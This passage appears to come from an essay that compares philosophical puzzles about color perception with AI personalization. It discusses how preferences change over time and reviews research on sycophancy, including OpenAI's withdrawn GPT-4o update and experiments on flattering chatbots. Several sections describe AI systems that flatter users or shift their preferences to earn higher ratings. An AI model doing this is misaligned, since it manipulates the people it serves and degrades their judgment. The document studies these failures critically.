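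*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of describing a rater to a model. The rater's own past ratings were the most useful, followed by a short description of the rater's values that an AI had inferred from those ratings. Demographics were generally the least useful, except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing a person's politics helped a great deal.

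Groups worked better when Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by their judgments. Color scientists similarly group observers by the lights they match rather than by age or nationality. For ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, two groups kept 60% of the useful information about individuals, and eight did about as well as a separate description for each person. Groups were less successful for hate speech and for a varied set of moral questions.

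Similarly, in the survey data that Ahn and colleagues studied, asking someone about the matter at hand tells us far more than a long profile of them does. In one dataset, a language model given people's demographics accounted for 2.19% of the variance in how they departed from the average answer, and a model given their full survey records accounted for 4.44%. In the retest dataset, people's earlier answers to the same items recovered 58% of the stable item-specific differences, compared with about 10% for the language model.

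Demographics matter for some tasks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports strong demographic patterns in ratings of toxicity and of conversations between doctors and patients, but weak ones for chatbot safety. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which concerns harmful posts about elections, the strongest association was between raters' political ideology and whether they labeled a post as speculation (0.27, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

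Traits can also matter in combination. Maurer and colleagues studied four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no single trait had a clear effect once the analysis allowed for differences between individual raters. Yet in one of those two, age had a larger effect among raters with strong political views, and the effect ran in opposite directions for liberals and conservatives. An average for each age group would hide this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against using the pattern in a group to infer how an individual member will judge.

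A demographic label can make predictions for a group worse. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 language models to judge texts, sometimes from the perspective of a particular group. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Naming a group generally moved the predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The effect appeared in models trained to follow instructions. A reward model trained on ratings by members of the group might do better, but a developer can't assume that naming a minority group in a prompt will make a model's ratings represent that group.

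### What a user can be wrong about

A developer who makes quality relative to users must again decide how finely to relativize it. Suppose Ana chooses the practice plan because she mistakenly thinks it covers parallel parking, which she keeps failing, and she notices the mistake when she rereads the plan. If quality for Ana is whatever she approves of now, the plan was better for her until she reread it. An accidental click on the wrong button would also have been right, unless the developer distinguishes clicking from approving. Under this definition, a trainer has no reason to give raters more time or clearer instructions, because a hurried choice is as correct as a careful one.

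If quality is relative to a group, Ana's misreading counts as an error, but so does a careful reader's disagreement with the group. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Two men chose the second point on a five-point scale and two chose the middle. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, which would be a poor score for women because it matches none of the four women's ratings. A model could predict the whole spread of ratings instead, but a chatbot would still have to decide whether to write such a comment.

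A trainer could also aim for a target between these two, such as the answer a user would choose most often if asked repeatedly. Choices caused by slips or passing moods would then count as errors, but choices that reflect unusual, steady tastes would not. If Ana misreads the plan in the same way every time, though, her usual choice will still be based on a mistake. Repeating questions also takes time that users could spend answering new ones. Zhang and colleagues try to get part of the benefit in less time by separating users' lasting traits from the circumstances of particular choices.

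A second look could reveal that mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* compares a standard based on consensus with one based on each rater's assessment of their own labels. Under the individual standard, Ana's label can be wrong by her own assessment, even if nobody else's opinion counts. This standard requires a careful review of at least some choices. Asking people to explain their choices may not be enough, since most of Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose.

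Stated criteria also let someone else check the result. The raters in *Personalized RewardBench* were not the users whose questions they read, but they could judge whether an answer met a user's criteria. If Ana says she wants help with parallel parking, anyone can see that the plan leaves it out. However, people rarely list everything they care about, so an answer can meet every stated criterion and still disappoint them.

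The most demanding target is what the user would approve of once informed. Ana would know what the plan leaves out, and Ben would know whether sympathetic answers help people pass. Using this target corrects mistakes that users would make every time, but users can still want different things. Ben could learn that the plan is more likely to help him pass and still prefer sympathy today.

Informed approval is also hard to measure, because most users never become fully informed. A developer could inform a sample of them and record their choices, but would first have to establish the relevant facts, which again means looking for one true answer. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them, and presentation can change the choice, as the example of survival and mortality rates shows. Ben may not want to read pass rates on the day he fails. The developer would then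 be giving him an answer he likes less now, based on a prediction about what he would like if he knew more. If the prediction is wrong, the system has overridden his preference without benefiting him, and he may never find out.

Ana and Ben might still choose differently when both know what the answers contain and are likely to achieve, and they might make the same choices again next week. In that case, none of the usual explanations for a mistake applies. A trainer then has about as much reason to score the answers separately for Ana and Ben as a relationalist has to say that the chip is one color for Brit and another for Mitt.

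## What happens when the perceiver or the rater changes

Even steady preferences can change over months, and a chatbot that Ana talks to every day may help to change hers. Giving Ana and Ben separate scores doesn't solve this, because Ana in July disagrees with Ana in January. Color vision also changes over time, and vision scientists have changed it on purpose.

### Colored filters and the seasons

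In *Color Perception Is Mediated by a Plastic Neural Mechanism*, Neitz, Carroll and colleagues (2002) tested whether living in colored light changes a person's unique yellow, the light that looks pure yellow to them. Four adults, including two of the researchers, spent 4, 8 or 12 hours a day in red or green light for 10 to 24 days at a time. They wore tinted contact lenses or goggles, or stayed in a room with filtered lamps. The researchers measured unique yellow just before each day's exposure, long after ordinary afterimages had faded.

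Everyone's unique yellow moved further from its starting point as the days passed. After enough red light, people consistently called some lights green that they had previously called red. Welbourne, Morland and Wade (2015), in *Human colour perception changes between seasons*, put the shifts at about 1.3 to 4.6 nanometers. The shifts took one to two weeks to wear off.

Neitz and colleagues attribute this to how the brain calibrates the L and M cone signals to a person's surroundings. If the two signals counted equally, unique yellow would be near 545 nanometers. It averages about 578, which implies the L signal counts only 0.64 times as much as the M signal. Ten days of colored light changed this balance by about 10%. In one test, an observer wore a red filter over one eye and kept the other covered. Unique yellow shifted in the covered eye as well, so at least part of the adjustment happens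 in the brain.

Four people is a small sample, but there is other evidence of slow changes. In *Very-long-term chromatic adaptation*, Belmore and Shevell (2008) had one observer repeat the procedure in red room lighting for 14 days. They found similar results when an observer looked at red lines on a screen for an hour a day. The direction of the shift is less certain. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, people who wore red glasses each day came to choose a greener light as pure yellow. This is apparently the reverse of what Neitz and colleagues found, and the researchers could only speculate about why.

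Ordinary surroundings may also shift unique yellow. Welbourne and colleagues tested 67 people in York, England, in winter and in summer. The wavelength people chose as pure yellow was shorter in summer, by 1.55 nanometers when they looked straight at the light and by 2.01 when they saw it off to one side. Unique green did not change detectably. The researchers suggest that summer foliage sends more green light to the eye and the brain compensates by giving the M signal about 3% less weight. They have not yet shown that the participants' surroundings changed by the amount this explanation requires.

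The same people mixed red and green light to match a yellow light, and their mixtures were the same in both seasons. This makes an equipment fault unlikely. It also fits the explanation that the weighting of cone signals changed, because matching lights produce equal cone signals, and these stay equal under any weighting. A color-matching table can therefore stay accurate for someone even when the light they see as pure yellow has changed.

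### One lamp in two seasons

Suppose Brit chooses 578 nanometers as pure yellow in January and 576 in July. A lamp that emits 578-nanometer light looks pure yellow to Brit in January and slightly reddish in July.

A relationalist says that the lamp was pure yellow for Brit in January and is a reddish yellow for Brit in July, and that Brit was right both times. The lamp need not have changed, just as a coat can become too small for a child without shrinking. On Byrne and Hilbert's view, the lamp has had one color throughout, so Brit has misperceived it in at least one season. This fits the common belief that lamps don't change color with the seasons, but we have no way to tell whether Brit sees yellow better in January or in July. We can't easily blame poor eyesight, since Brit's eyes were healthy both times. A dispositionalist has to say which season counts as normal, as well as which perceiver,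 and an eliminativist says that only the lamp's appearance has changed.

Relationalism doesn't determine whether a lamp maker should use the wavelength that looks pure yellow to Brit in January or the one that does in July. If Brit orders a lamp in January for delivery in July, the maker should probably choose the July wavelength, since that is when Brit will start using the lamp. But no single wavelength will look pure yellow to Brit in both seasons, so neither choice will work year-round for a lamp that hangs in the kitchen.

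The maker could also try to change the customer. Suppose the lamp emits 580 nanometers and the customer sees pure yellow at 577, so the lamp looks too red. If wearing red contact lenses for ten days raises the customer's pure yellow by 3 nanometers, the complaint disappears, at least for a week or two. According to relationalism, the lamp is now pure yellow for the customer, who sees it correctly. Most customers would still have preferred a different lamp, but the theory doesn't explain what was wrong with giving them the lenses.

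### When changing the user scores higher than serving the user

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for AI systems. An ordinary reward function R(s, a, s′) scores an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′). The system's actions can change θ as well as s. The same action can then score differently before and after the person changes, so the developer has to decide which score to use.

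Suppose a chatbot gives Ana feedback on her driving practice every week. She rates honest feedback 6 out of 10, and receiving it doesn't change her preferences. At first she rates praise only 4, because she wants to pass her driving test. After two weeks of praise she comes to prefer it, and she rates it 9 from the third week on. The table gives the totals over ten weeks.

| Whose ratings count | Honest feedback | Praise |
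|---|---|---|
| Ana at the start | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Ana as she is each week | 10 × 6 = 60 | 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80 |
| Ana at the end | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

A system trained to maximize the ratings Ana gives each week will praise her, even if nobody intends it, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher total. This could happen even if a personalized reward model kept its estimate of Ana up to date and predicted her ratings correctly every week.

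The outcome depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. Over three weeks, honest feedback scores 18 points and praise scores 17, but over four weeks praise scores 26 and honest feedback 24. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change once but not back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that optimizes over a long enough period will change them. But a short period isn't always safer, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and the loss of trust lowers the total only later.

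Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that learn from clicks to the middle row of the table. They compare the usual training on human feedback to the bottom row, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. An answer that flatters raters into approving it can then score as well as one that gives them what they wanted.

### Approval as a reward for flattery

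OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and started to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive flattery and agreement sycophancy.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, the company said it had focused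 too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This was the company's own early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. There is also no evidence that the update changed what users wanted. Still, users approved of the model in tests, and the company withdrew it within days.

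Experiments give better evidence about how flattery affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that they also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

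As in Ana's case, the chatbot that shifted people's judgment also got better ratings. But the other chatbot was instructed to find fault, so some people may have preferred the agreeable one only because the other was harsh. The experiment also had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made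 people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

The more sycophantic version had less of this moderating effect, but it didn't push people further apart than deciding alone did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, so people don't always prefer more flattery. They may enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel but find similar flattery tiresome when deciding how to invest.

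Flattery can also make people more confident without making them better informed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot's default replies made people who were trying to discover a hidden rule more confident but no closer to the truth. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one did. Warning users may help, since simulated users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) were misled much less often when they knew that a chatbot might flatter them. Even then, flattery generally did more harm than errors unrelated to their beliefs.

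Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for flattery in three large sets of human preference data. In one of them, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and much of the extra agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits people from five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

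Even a small preference for agreement can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring ones.

### Whether personalization makes models more flattering

OpenAI also pointed out in its first statement that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users. A model with information about what Ana wants might rely less on general flattery, but that information would also show which flattery works on her.

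Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points.

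*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though profiles did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building them.

The effect also depends on what the model is doing. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of fictional users and had an AI judge compare the answers with unpersonalized ones. When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in about 66% of comparisons, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27%. Knowing about the user therefore mostly led models to question that view more. In debates, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position about 70% of the time. On factual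 questions, personal details made no systematic difference.

Personalization usually makes answers warmer and often makes models more likely to give in to the user. Ana may simply like the warmer answers, but her approval can't make her ready for the driving test.

These experiments only added information about users to the prompts of models that were already trained. A personalized reward model would also affect training. If Ana rates flattery highly and Ben doesn't, the reward model would learn to reward flattery in responses to Ana, and an average over all users could hide how much flattery she gets.

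### Which Ana to serve

One remedy is to keep serving Ana as she was at the start, which in the table means giving her honest feedback. But people also change for good reasons, and a fixed reward works against those changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In Freedman's larger-scale example, an AI built in 1956 with its makers' values and then used as widely as today's models would have held later generations to those values.

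A system that serves the earlier person can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition would push him into that life.

Serving Ana as she is at the end takes into account what she has learned, and people often judge better in hindsight. Freedman similarly proposes keeping a model's component scores fixed and estimating new weights from new raters as a society's values shift. But later approval counts no matter how the system obtained it. In the table, Ana favors praise even more in her final ratings than in her weekly ones. New raters could include people whose values the AI had already changed.

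A developer could instead require the earlier and the later person to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that lets a system act only in ways that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. Among the permitted options, it must not choose one if another would be better for some versions and worse for none. The rule can exclude almost every action. In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores this −100 and the Bob he would become scores it +100, so the system may only do nothing.

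The rule can also permit too much. If Ana would give 0 points to a week without feedback, both versions of her prefer praise to no feedback. The changed Ana prefers praise to honest feedback, so neither praise nor honest feedback is better for both versions, and the rule allows either.

The strictest remedy is to forbid any influence, so that Ana's preferences develop as they would have without the chatbot. This would prevent the chatbot from giving her a taste for praise, but it would also prevent a good tutor from giving her a taste for difficult exercises. The developer would also need to know how she would have changed on her own.

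Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including versions of these four, and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. They still hope for acceptable compromises, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of which wishes count.

A developer can check whether a system is changing its users. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure their chatbot's influence because some participants had decided without it. A company could keep a random group of users on an older version for a few months while the rest use the new one, and then ask both groups to rate the same answers. If their ratings differed, the new version would probably have changed what people approve of, and higher ratings from its users would be weaker evidence that it serves them better. The test wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse, since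 a good driving tutor would change Ana's ratings too.
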